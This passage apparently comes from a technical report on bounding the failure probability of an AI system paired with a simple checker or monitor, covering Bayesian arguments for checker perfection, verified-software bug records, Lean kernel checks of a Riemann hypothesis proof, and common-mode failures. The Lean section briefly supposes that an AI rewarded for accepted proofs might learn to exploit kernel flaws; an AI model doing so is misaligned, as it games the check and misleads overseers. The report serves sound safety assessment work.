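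The impressive record of aircraft software is hard to turn into a value for pB. The Airbus A320 family had made some 80 million flights by 2013, apparently without a critical failure of its flight-control systems. Those systems use several diverse channels, so we cannot tell from the record how many of the individual programs were perfect. Aircraft software without a diverse backup has had serious faults. In 2008, for example, a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data caused an accident to an Airbus A330 off Australia. A program that has never failed may also be imperfect but have a very low failure rate.

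### Why clean tests add so little

That last possibility limits what testing can contribute. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a checker is perfect and thinks there is a 5% chance that its pfd is 10⁻³ or worse. The remaining 5% is the chance that the checker is imperfect but fails less often than that.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to beliefs like these. The worst prior puts one 5% at a pfd of exactly 10⁻³ and the other at a pfd so close to zero that no test would ever reveal it. Let θ be the initial confidence in perfection, and x the probability that the pfd is y or worse. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in perfection is at least

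θ / [1 − x + x(1 − y)ⁿ].

As n grows, the last term disappears and the confidence levels off at θ / (1 − x), here 0.9 / 0.95, or 94.7%. Clean tests rule out bad checkers, but they cannot distinguish a perfect checker from one that fails once in 10¹⁵ demands. If the assessor says nothing about how bad an imperfect checker might be, the worst prior puts all of the doubt on failure probabilities just above zero, and confidence never rises above 90%.

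So in this example, endless testing can at best cut pB from 10% to 5.3%. With an AI channel at 10⁻³, that lowers the bound on the pair from 10⁻⁴ to 5.3 × 10⁻⁵.

Zhao and colleagues found this disappointing and looked for reasonable ways to exclude the worst priors. They argue that an assessor should rarely believe there is, say, a 20% chance that the pfd is exactly 0.1234. (An exception might be software that is known to struggle with leap seconds, which occur at a known rate.) As an illustration, they allowed only smooth, single-peaked curves from one mathematical family, the beta distributions:

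| Clean tests | Worst prior | Worst single-peaked beta prior | Pfds between 0 and 10⁻³ ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 92.9% | 95.7% | 96.1% |
| 10,000 | 94.7% | 99.3% | Over 99.99% |
| 100,000 | 94.7% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |

The last column shows how fast confidence would grow if a checker could only be perfect or fairly bad, with the whole 10% of doubt at 10⁻³. Zhao and colleagues do not think anyone could reasonably hold that belief about a checker. The middle column is more plausible, but it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the assessor also allows U-shaped curves from the same family, confidence after 100,000 clean tests falls back to 94.8%. Zhao and colleagues accept that a regulator could fairly refuse to assume a beta distribution. The first column needs no assumption about shape, so it is the safest to use in a safety case.

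### Learning from earlier checkers

pB describes the process that produced the checker, so an assessor can also learn about pB from other products of the same process. Companies have long argued informally that people should trust their new system because similar ones have worked well. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2018), in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, worked out how much confidence such a record justifies.

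In their simplest example, every imperfect product has a pfd of 10⁻³, and nobody knows what share of the products are perfect. The assessor starts with a 5% doubt that the share is at least 90%, and a 10% doubt that it is at least 99%. None of the earlier products has ever failed:

| Earlier products | Clean demands on each | Doubt that at least 90% are perfect | Doubt that at least 99% are perfect |
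|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 2.1% | 7.1% |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.05% | 5.3% |

A product with a pfd of 10⁻³ will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 demands, so running each product for longer adds almost nothing, while having more products helps a lot. But if the imperfect products have a pfd of 10⁻⁶, ten products that each handle 10,000 demands without a failure hardly reduce the 5% doubt.

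Zhao and colleagues doubt that many assessors will have a long list of earlier products to draw on. Even if each earlier product could be certified as perfect, the arithmetic for testing a pfd implies that an assessor with no prior belief would need about 460 of them to show with 99% confidence that pB is below 10⁻², and about 46,000 for 10⁻⁴. No developer has a track record that long, so a claim at the lower end of Littlewood and Rushby's range has to rest on analysis of the particular checker.

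When Zhao and colleagues stopped assuming how often imperfect products fail, they found that a good record could reduce confidence. In one example, ten products without a failure raised the assessor's doubt from 5% to 5.7%. Under the worst prior, the clean record is evidence for a process that makes no unreliable products but makes slightly fewer perfect ones than the assessor wants to claim. The rest fail too rarely for the failures to show up in testing.

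The assessor can sometimes avoid this by stating more beliefs, including a firm limit on how likely a product is to be imperfect and still pass the tests. With one such set of beliefs, 50 clean products cut the doubt from 5% to 0.8%, but with another, ten clean products raised it to 8.3%. Anyone who wants to use a track record should therefore settle these beliefs with the regulator before looking at the result.

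### Nearly perfect checkers

If testing cannot distinguish perfection from a tiny failure rate, a safety case may not need to either. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues proposed claiming only that a checker is quasi-perfect, with a pfd no greater than some number ε, small enough that the checker will probably never fail in its lifetime. A reactor protection system might face two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure, ε has to satisfy

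(1 − ε)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.99, so ε ≈ 10⁻⁴.

Let pB now be the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect. If it is quasi-perfect, the pair cannot fail more often than the checker alone would, which is at most ε. If it is not, the proof again assumes that it fails whenever the AI does. Adding the two cases gives

P(pair fails) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB.

Setting ε to zero gives the original product. With pA = 10⁻³, pB = 10⁻² and the reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴, the bound is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the bound for a possibly perfect checker. Nearly all of the bound comes from ε, because the first term is not reduced to account for the demands the AI channel handles correctly. An ε small enough for a reactor's lifetime can therefore be too large to support a strong claim about a single demand. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁶ reduces the bound to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

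In exchange, tests can raise confidence in quasi-perfection much further than confidence in perfection. Zhao and colleagues give an example with ε = 10⁻⁶ and a main channel at 10⁻⁴, in which the process that built the checker produces perfect programs at least 90% of the time:

| Clean demands | pB for perfection | Pair's pfd | pB for quasi-perfection | Pair's pfd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7% | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.7% | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
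| 100,000 | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.00013% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

All these limits on the pair's pfd hold with at least 85% confidence. Quasi-perfection gives the lower limit only at 10 million demands. Zhao and colleagues suggest that its advantage begins when the number of tests exceeds 1/ε, here a million. An assessor can calculate both limits and use the lower one, since both are conservative.

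This works well for a reactor, whose checker rarely has to act. An AI service that makes a million risky decisions a day would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ to have a 99% chance of a year without a failure. By the same rule, the benefit would begin only after more than 30 billion clean tests.

Quasi-perfection also depends on the operational profile, as any pfd does. A quasi-perfect checker may have a flaw that almost no demand triggers. If attackers find the flaw, or a retrained AI starts producing the demands that trigger it, the checker may fail often.

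### The record of verified software

Outside researchers have now examined some software with machine-checked proofs closely enough to show where its faults tend to be. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which coordinate work across several computers. Through code review and testing, the researchers found 16 bugs, many with serious effects such as crashing a server.

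In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Faria (2017) pointed out that all of those bugs lay where verified parts met other components. They were in the specifications, the thin layer of code that connects the verified program to its surroundings, and supporting tools. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in the verified protocols and found none, whereas unverified distributed systems had many known protocol bugs. In the same thread, Jones (2017) objected that the fair comparison is with software on which people have spent the same resources using other methods. That is a reasonable objection to the claim that proof is the best use of a budget, but an assessor who wants a value for pB mainly needs to know what proof does not cover.

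MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems*, a set of lecture notes on the paper, lists some of the assumptions these systems depend on. For example, they rely on an unverified operating system to send messages. A specification may also be too weak, for instance if it leaves open whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

Compilers, which translate source code into programs a computer can run, show a similar pattern. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported on three years of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. They found more than 325 new bugs, and every conventional compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found only a few wrong-code errors, all in parts the proof did not cover. After its developers fixed those errors, the researchers found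 no more in about six years of processor time.

These results fit Rushby's ranking fairly well, since wrong specifications and gaps in coverage account for much of the trouble, although the tools also had problems. The results weigh against setting pB at 10⁻⁴ just because a checker comes with a proof, since all three distributed systems had bugs despite their proofs. Those systems were much more complicated than a good checker should be, and a crash would not count against perfection if it left everything in a safe state. But even a simple checker has to receive inputs and send its stop command, and Fonseca and colleagues found bugs in that kind of code.

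### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The clearest example of a simple checker for AI is a program that checks mathematical proofs. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could read all of it, but Lean passes every proof through a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the rules of logic. A perfect kernel would reject a wrong proof, however the AI found it.

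Kernels can be very small. Rushby mentions that the kernel of HOL Light, an older proof system, has about 400 lines, and that a stronger version of HOL Light proved this kernel sound, meaning that it never accepts a false proof. The version had to be stronger because, by a theorem of Gödel's, a sound system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness. Lean's official kernel is larger and is written in C++.

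Lean's official kernel has had soundness bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that people found very few such bugs for many years, then a short spike in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs. The spike also affected other checkers for Lean and other proof systems. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, published two reports on bugs in the kernel in August alone.

The years in which no flaw surfaced were weaker evidence that the kernel was perfect than they seemed. A proof checker faces a demand, in this report's sense, only when someone gives it a false proof, so the correct proofs that Lean accepted were not demands. Most of the false ones were presumably honest mistakes, which are unlikely to hit an obscure flaw in the kernel. The kernel may have been close to quasi-perfect for human mathematicians, but it was not perfect. An AI rewarded for every accepted proof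 might learn to look for such flaws. Breitner considers this concern theoretical so far, having seen no AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked to.

Lean's developers responded with more and better checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under Breitner's close supervision. Consistency here means that everything the kernel accepts has a model in set theory, which rules out ordinary programming mistakes that would let a false proof through. The official kernel checked the consistency proof, which assumes that the set theory is itself consistent.

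Bugs could remain in the compiler and the supporting code that turn con-leche into a running program. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into another language, Rust, and to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. The two programs depend on different compilers, and de Moura thinks the compilers are very unlikely to share a bug.

Many of these programs checked the Riemann proof within a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules of the proof, and that three independent checkers, con-leche, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the proof. Nanoda took less than half an hour. The main theorems relied on only three axioms, all standard in Lean.

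The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds, which cover the same hazards that Rushby listed. First, experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Second, dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file. Third, two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in the proof was exactly the one in Mathlib. Fourth, several checkers accepted the proof, and this was the only ground that concerned the kernels.

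Re-checking a proof with several checkers helps because only one of them has to be perfect. If five checkers each have a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance that all five are imperfect is at most 1%. It would be 10⁻¹⁰ if their flaws were independent, but they all implement the same logic, and con-ron copies con-leche's algorithm. Even if all five are imperfect, a false proof has to exploit a flaw in each to pass, and flaws in separately written programs will often differ. According to a presentation by Lean (2026), disagreements between kernels also expose bugs that neither would catch alone. By December 2026, developers had entered 36 checkers in a public comparison.

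Few other checkers for AI could get this much support. A proof checker needs no sensors and has no deadline, and anyone who doubts its answer can run a different checker on the same file. A monitor meant to stop an AI agent from deleting a database must act before the deletion, using whatever information it receives, and someone has to define in advance which deletions are harmful. Even with a machine-checked proof, claiming a pB of 10⁻² for such a monitor would be ambitious.

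## Combining beliefs about the AI and the checker

The product bound, pA × pB, needs values for pA and pB, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, such as "95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁴". Combining two such beliefs requires care because they are usually linked.

### Why the beliefs are linked

Suppose two coins come from the same mint. Someone who knows each coin's chance of heads learns nothing about one coin's tosses from the other's. But if nobody knows those chances and the first coin lands heads twenty times in a row, most people would suspect the mint and trust the second coin less.

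The AI and the checker are like the two coins. Once pA and pB are known, a failure by the AI doesn't change the probability that the checker is perfect, but an assessor unsure of both values can learn about one from the other. Zhao and colleagues point out that an AI failure may be a sign that the whole task is difficult. An error in the list of hazards that both teams worked from would also be a reason to doubt both channels.

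Suppose an assessor sees a 90% chance that the task is as manageable as it looks, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻³. Otherwise the task is much harder, and pA is 10⁻² and pB is 10⁻¹. The assessor's mean for pA is then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and for pB about 1.1 × 10⁻², and multiplying the means gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the two bad values come together, so the mean of the product is

0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁴,

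which is about eight times higher. In general,

E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB).

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two fallible channels. In their formula the covariance comes from demands that are hard for both channels, whereas here it comes from the assessor's own uncertainty, which more knowledge could reduce.

In principle, the assessor could account for the link by stating a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of pA and pB, but few people can do this. *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2012) suggests that people find it harder to judge how two uncertain quantities depend on each other than to judge either one alone. Evidence is also limited, because a developer usually has one AI and one checker, and a single pair cannot show whether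 high values of pA tend to go with high values of pB.

Even a crude joint distribution requires the assessor to specify many probabilities. If the assessor divides the possible values of pA and pB into three ranges each, there are nine combinations and eight probabilities to choose freely. Separate beliefs about pA and pB provide only four of the eight constraints needed to determine them.

Littlewood and Rushby included the link between beliefs about the AI and beliefs about the checker in a term for common-mode failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo thought this term was the hardest quantity to estimate. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (2013), they therefore looked for bounds that hold however the beliefs are linked, so that an assessor needs only separate beliefs about the AI and the checker.

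### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Their simplest result is a lower bound on how confident an assessor can be in the pair. Suppose an assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, the pair's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. The pfd can be higher only if at least one of the claims is false, and the chance of that is at most 5% + 10% = 15%. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

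Write a and b for the claimed limits on pA and pB, and αA and αB for the doubts about them. Then

P(pair's pfd < a × b) ≥ 1 − (αA + αB).

In the worst case, the two doubts never overlap, so there is a 15% chance that exactly one claim is false and an 85% chance that both are true. The chance that both are true would be 85.5% if the beliefs were independent and 90% if the doubts overlapped as much as possible. The link between the beliefs can therefore change this probability by at most five percentage points. In the most plausible kind of link, evidence against the AI is also evidence against the checker, which makes the doubts overlap more and so increases confidence that both claims are true.

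Justifying the two beliefs is the hard part. About 30,000 tests without a failure would support the belief about the AI. An assessor with no prior belief would need to see about 23,000 earlier products of the same process, all perfect, to justify the belief about the checker. A claim of 10⁻⁸ for a real AI and checker would therefore depend almost entirely on analysis of the checker.

An assessor who can state several beliefs about each channel gets several claims about the pair. In an example from Littlewood and Povyakalo, the assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 99% sure that it is below 10⁻³. They are also 95% sure that pB is below 10⁻² and 99.9% sure that it is below 10⁻¹:

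| Claim for pA | Claim for pB | Claim for the pair | Confidence, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 90% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 94.9% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 94% |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 98.9% |

The third row gives less confidence in a weaker claim than the second row gives in a stronger one. The two rows are consistent because both figures are only lower limits. Anyone who is 94.9% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶ must be at least that confident that it is below 10⁻⁵, so the assessor can ignore the third row.

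An assessor who has a complete curve for each belief can try every way of dividing a given total doubt between the two channels and keep the best. In one example, the assessor has 10% doubt that pA is below 10⁻³ and 10% doubt that pB is below 10⁻². The simple rule gives a bound of 10⁻⁵ for the pair, with 20% doubt. The assessor can instead claim 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with 10% doubt by starting from slightly weaker claims about each channel, each with about 5% doubt.

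Zhao and colleagues extended the rule to quasi-perfect checkers and to longer chains of reasoning. For a quasi-perfect checker, they added three doubts of 5%, one about the AI and two about the process that built the checker, which left 85% confidence in the limits.

A reviewer of Zhao and colleagues' paper asked why assessors who were unwilling to describe a whole distribution would be more willing to state a few points on it, when a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues accepted that the task remains difficult. They wrote that if an assessor cannot defend even these few beliefs, the honest course is to refuse to make the claim.

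The rule also depends on the product bound, so it works only for a checker that might be perfect. Adding the doubts does not justify multiplying the failure rates of two fallible channels.

### Bounds on the mean

Confidence statements don't specify how likely failure is if a claim is false. To find the probability that the pair fails on the next demand, an assessor has to include those cases by taking the mean of pA × pB over all the values of pA and pB they consider possible.

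Take an assessor who is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% sure that pB is below 10⁻². The rule gives 90% confidence that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁷. For the mean, the worst case is that both claims are false together. The assessor has set no limit on how bad the AI and the checker could then be, so in that 5% of cases the AI may always fail and the checker may be certain to be imperfect:

0.95 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻² + 0.05 × 1 × 1 ≈ 0.05.

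The same beliefs therefore support 90% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻⁷, but they also allow a mean failure probability as high as one in twenty. As with a single system, a stronger claim would hardly lower the mean. Reducing the doubt about just one channel helps more. With 1% doubt about the checker and 5% about the AI, the bound on the mean falls to about 0.01, because the probability that both claims are false is at most 1%.

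Doubt dominates the mean because it is much larger than the claims. Bishop and colleagues note that assessors can rarely collect enough evidence to remove doubt completely. Typically a few per cent remains, while the claims are in thousandths or millionths. The doubt would have to be about 10⁻⁷ to contribute no more to the mean than the claimed 10⁻⁷ does.

A firm upper limit on each value makes a large difference. Suppose the assessor is also certain that pA is no higher than 10⁻³ and pB no higher than 10⁻¹. The worst case in the doubtful 5% is then much milder:

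0.95 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.05 × 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ ≈ 5.1 × 10⁻⁶.

The accepted manuscript of the 2013 paper gives 10⁻⁵ for this example because one term in its sum is a hundred times too large. In 2017, Zhao and colleagues obtained 5.2 × 10⁻⁶ for a quasi-perfect checker with otherwise identical beliefs, which agrees with the lower figure.

These limits have to be certain, or very nearly so. A one-in-a-thousand chance that both are wrong, with no limit on how wrong, would raise the bound back to about 10⁻³. Testing can make very high values of pA extremely unlikely, since an AI that fails half the time will not pass a hundred tests. It is harder to see how anyone could be certain that pB is below 10⁻¹, because a misunderstanding about what the checker should do might affect every program that the process produces.

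Littlewood and Povyakalo also considered an assessor who has no upper limits but knows that the mean of pA is at most 10⁻⁵ and the mean of pB at most 10⁻². They give the bound

(10⁻⁵ × 10⁻²) / √(0.05 × 0.05) = 2 × 10⁻⁶.

The arithmetic is right, but the bound is invalid because the lemma behind it is false. An assessor could assign a probability of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ to the case where the AI always fails and the checker is imperfect, and satisfy every condition in the example. That case alone puts the pair's mean at 9.5 × 10⁻⁶, almost five times the supposed maximum.

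Zhao, Littlewood, Povyakalo and colleagues replaced the lemma in 2017. The new lemma gives a bound of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ for this example. A simpler argument gives a tighter bound. The pair cannot fail more often than the AI alone, so its mean cannot exceed the AI's mean of 10⁻⁵. This bound includes no credit for the checker, and the example of 9.5 in a million shows that the stated beliefs justify hardly any.

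The checker earns credit again if the assessor can also limit how widely each belief is spread. For any link between the beliefs, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

E[pA × pB] ≤ √(E[pA²] × E[pB²]).

If each belief has a standard deviation of at most four times its mean, the right-hand side is at most 17 times the product of the means, here 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. Beliefs that include a small chance of disaster like the one above don't meet this condition, since the standard deviation of pA in that example is about 300 times its mean.

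Engineers often argue informally that pessimistic figures for each channel will make up for any dependence. The same inequality gives a sound version of this argument. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that raising each mean by one standard deviation before multiplying is always enough. This method works because the dependence here is between beliefs about pA and pB. Dependence between the failures of two fallible channels needs other evidence.

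| What the assessor knows | Bound on the pair's mean pfd |
|---|---|
| pA below 10⁻⁵ and pB below 10⁻², each with 95% confidence | 0.05 |
| Also, pA certainly at most 10⁻³ and pB at most 10⁻¹ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Instead of those limits, means of at most 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ |
| Those means, and standard deviations at most four times as large | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Those means, and beliefs known to be independent | 10⁻⁷ |

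### Choosing between confidence and the mean

The mean is the right figure for a decision that depends on expected harm. Multiplying it by the number of demands gives the expected number of failures, including those that would happen if the claims were false.

As with a single system, though, the mean pfd is the probability of failure only for the next demand. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the pair's pfd is 10⁻⁷ and a 5% chance that the pair always fails. The mean is about 0.05. If the pair failed with that probability on each of 100 independent demands, it would have a 0.6% chance of surviving them all. The true chance is about 95%, because a pair that survives the first demand must have the pfd of 10⁻⁷.

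For a checker that may be perfect, the mean of pB is the useful figure for assessing risk over the system's lifetime. An assessor who is 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴, and specifies nothing else about it, has to allow for a chance of up to about 10% that the checker is imperfect. The pair's chance of ever failing could then be as high as 10%, even though the assessor can claim with 85% confidence that its pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

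A confidence statement suits a regulator who has set a limit and wants to know how sure the assessor is that the system meets it. Littlewood and Povyakalo tentatively favoured this form, and argued that an assessor who is happy with 1% doubt about each channel should also be happy with 2% doubt about the pair. A confidence statement also lets the assessor include that doubt in the safety case for a whole plant or vehicle, although Littlewood and Povyakalo warned that this could be very difficult in a complex case. If ten parts each come with 5% doubt, adding the doubts leaves only 50% confidence in the whole.

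For an AI system that could do great harm, the mean seems the better basis for deciding whether to deploy it, because a confidence statement stays the same however bad the unlikely cases are. A developer who reports only "90% confidence in 10⁻⁷" encourages readers to treat 10⁻⁷ as the failure probability, even though the same beliefs allow a probability 500,000 times higher. If the developer also reported the upper limits and the evidence for them, readers could calculate the mean themselves.

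### Learning from a record of the pair

After the pair goes into service, an assessor will want to update these beliefs using its operating record. Each demand has four possible results, because each channel can succeed or fail. A model that records only system failures treats three of these results as the same success. This model is simpler because it needs only a distribution for the failure probability of the whole system, rather than a joint distribution for the probabilities that each channel fails and that both fail together.

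Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, compared this with a model that uses all four results. Popov doubted that the simpler model saves much effort, because experts still have to work out a distribution for the system from what they know about its channels.

Popov's starting beliefs followed the worst case behind the product bound, in which an imperfect checker fails whenever the AI does. In the example, the AI's pfd has a mean of about 10⁻³ and the checker has a 50% chance of being perfect. The pair then handles 5,000 demands:

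| Result | Model that records only system failures | Model that records both channels |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | More confidence in the pair | More confidence, but a smaller gain |
| One AI failure, which the checker catches | Same as no failures | The checker is certainly perfect |
| One checker failure, while the AI succeeds | Same as no failures | The checker is certainly imperfect |
| Both fail on one demand | The checker is certainly imperfect | The checker is certainly imperfect |

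The third row shows the clearest fault in the simpler model. The checker's failure proves that it is imperfect, yet under the simpler model the demand counts as a success and raises confidence in the pair. Operators can see such failures in a reactor, where both channels face every demand. But in a monitored architecture, the checker has nothing to catch while the AI behaves well, so testers have to present hazards to the checker directly.

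Even a record without failures can lead to overconfidence if the model uses only system failures. In Popov's example, 5,000 clean demands raise the chance that the checker is perfect from 50% to about 86% under such a model. If the model uses both channels' records and the least favourable of Popov's priors, the chance stays at 50%. The full record shows that the AI never failed, so the pair would have succeeded without the checker. The simpler model allows for a perfect checker catching a bad AI's failures, so the clean record makes a perfect checker more likely. As a result, the simpler model gives a mean pfd for the pair of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ for the fuller model.

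The fuller model also gives an absurd result, in the second row. Its prior includes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect checker cannot catch any of the AI's failures. The first time the checker catches one, Bayes' rule therefore makes the assessor certain that the checker is perfect and that the pair will never fail. The same assumption is harmless in the product bound, where it only replaces an unknown probability with 1.

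This would happen often with AI. An AI channel with a pfd of 10⁻³ fails about five times in 5,000 demands, and a decent checker will catch most or all of those failures. If an imperfect checker would catch 90% of them, one catch should raise a 50% belief that the checker is perfect to only 53%, and five catches in a row should raise it to only 63%.

Popov also objects that the worst-case prior is hard to believe, because it implies that the checker is either perfect or at least as unreliable as the AI. A simple, carefully built checker with one obscure flaw would be imperfect but still more reliable than the AI. Popov thinks other ways of combining possible perfection with conservative assessment may avoid these problems, and leaves them to future work.

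If an assessor's beliefs about pA and the checker's perfection are independent before testing, they may no longer be independent after a clean run by the pair. An argument for independence made before testing therefore does not justify multiplying the means afterwards.

Popov groups the 2013 paper with work that treats the system as a single unit, but this criticism does not undermine the paper's confidence rule or the valid bounds on the mean. Both use the assessor's beliefs about each channel after all the evidence is in, and neither does any updating. The product bound also still holds, since it doesn't use a record. For a record without failures, Popov confirmed that updating with the fuller model preserves the worst-case assumptions. The criticism does apply to using those assumptions as a prior and then updating on a record that contains failures, and to judging a possibly perfect checker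 from system failures alone.

An assessor can avoid both mistakes by updating their beliefs about each channel separately before combining them. This requires a log of what each channel did on every demand, including the AI failures that the checker stopped. The assessor should give a catch by the checker only as much weight as their beliefs about imperfect checkers justify.

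## Common-mode failure and the ceiling it sets

The product bound treats the AI channel and the checker as separate systems, but real pairs nearly always share something, such as a sensor or a computer. A single fault in the shared part can defeat both, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Such failures limit how much confidence a checker can add, because proving the checker correct does not rule out faults outside it.

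### What the two parts can share

| Shared element | How one fault could defeat both |
|---|---|
| Sensors or data | Glare blinds the one camera that both a car's AI and its checker rely on |
| Hardware or software platform | An operating-system bug freezes both, and the machine carries on with its last command |
| Understanding of the task | Both teams work from a list of hazards that leaves one out |
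| The mechanism that joins them | The checker raises an alarm, but the switch that should act on it ignores it |

Adding more copies of the same equipment does not help with any of these. A 2026 consultation draft of *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, warns that overall reliability is limited by the possibility of common-cause failure, "not ... the number of redundant trains" (parallel sets of safety equipment).

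The draft's main remedies are diversity and physical separation. Under the draft, the most important safety systems should preferably detect a fault through different variables. For example, a reactor fault might change both temperature and pressure, and a thermometer and a pressure gauge are less likely to fail together than two thermometers.

Separation does little to prevent failures caused by a misunderstood requirement. Testing may not help either, because whoever judges the results often works from the same requirement and will count the failure as a success.

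### The Airbus A340 fuel emergency

On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 was flying from Hong Kong to London with 311 people on board when one engine ran out of fuel and a second began to. The aircraft still carried more than 25 tonnes of fuel. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch's *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (2007) explains what went wrong.

Each engine drew fuel from its own wing tank, and two fuel computers kept those tanks topped up from others elsewhere in the aircraft. Each computer rated its own health, and the healthier one was in charge. About three hours after take-off, the computer in charge lost its outputs. Its commands no longer reached the pumps and valves, and its warnings no longer reached the cockpit. Several safeguards should have caught this:

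- The second computer should have taken over. It had probably rated itself as even less healthy because of earlier faults, so it stayed on standby.
- A separate processor inside each computer worked out the fuel quantity with a different algorithm. It should have shut the computer down when a low-fuel warning failed to go out, but an oversight in that version of the software had removed its ability to do so.
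- The pilots opened the fuel display six times. The total was correct, and no procedure required them to check how the fuel was distributed between the tanks.
- A separate fuel-measuring unit had its own low-fuel signal as a back-up. The computer that issued cockpit warnings ignored this signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and it detected that at least one was still working.

The first warning should have appeared nearly eight hours before the engine stopped. When the second engine began to lose power, the commander opened the valves connecting the tanks, and that engine recovered. The aircraft landed safely in Amsterdam on three engines.

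The back-up signal was the nearest thing to a simple checker. The investigators concluded that the measuring unit would have produced the signal, but the mechanism connecting it to the cockpit blocked it. Littlewood and Rushby trace the failure to a flawed idea of how to judge whether a fuel computer was healthy, which both left a failed computer in charge and suppressed the back-up signal. They suggest that the designers had the system ignore the signal to avoid false alarms, since a working fuel computer had more sensor data.

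The fuel computers, measuring units and warning computers all passed bench tests afterwards. Testing each part on its own could not reveal a flaw in the rules that connected them.

European rules already required an independent low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and all helicopters, but not on large aeroplanes. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch recommended extending the requirement to large aeroplanes, and asked Airbus to let the back-up signal trigger a warning whatever the state of the other systems. The following year the European aviation regulator, EASA, issued *Airworthiness Directive 2006-0287* (2006), on modifying both the fuel control system and the warning computer.

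### Adding shared faults to the bound

Littlewood and Rushby account for common-mode failure with one more number, C, the assessor's probability that a shared fault exists. If there is one, they assume the worst, which is that the AI channel always fails and the checker is imperfect, so the pair fails on every demand. If there is no shared fault, they treat the assessor's beliefs about the two channels as independent. Write PA and PB for the assessor's mean estimates of pA and pB in that second case. Adding the two cases gives

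P(pair fails) ≤ C × 1 + (1 − C) × PA × PB.

The system is worth using only if C is small, so 1 − C is nearly 1 and the bound is close to C + PA × PB.

In their example, C is 10⁻⁵, PA is 10⁻³ and PB is 10⁻²:

10⁻⁵ + (1 − 10⁻⁵) × 10⁻³ × 10⁻² ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵.

The AI channel alone would fail about once in 1,000 demands, so the checker improves the claim about 50-fold. Half of the remaining risk comes from shared faults, which a better checker cannot reduce:

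| Probability that the checker is imperfect | Bound on the pair's pfd | Improvement on the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 9 times |
| 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 times |
| 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ | 99 times |
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 100 times |

Cutting the probability that the checker is imperfect tenfold, from 10⁻² to 10⁻³, lowers the bound by only 45%. In general, the improvement is

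PA / (C + PA × PB),

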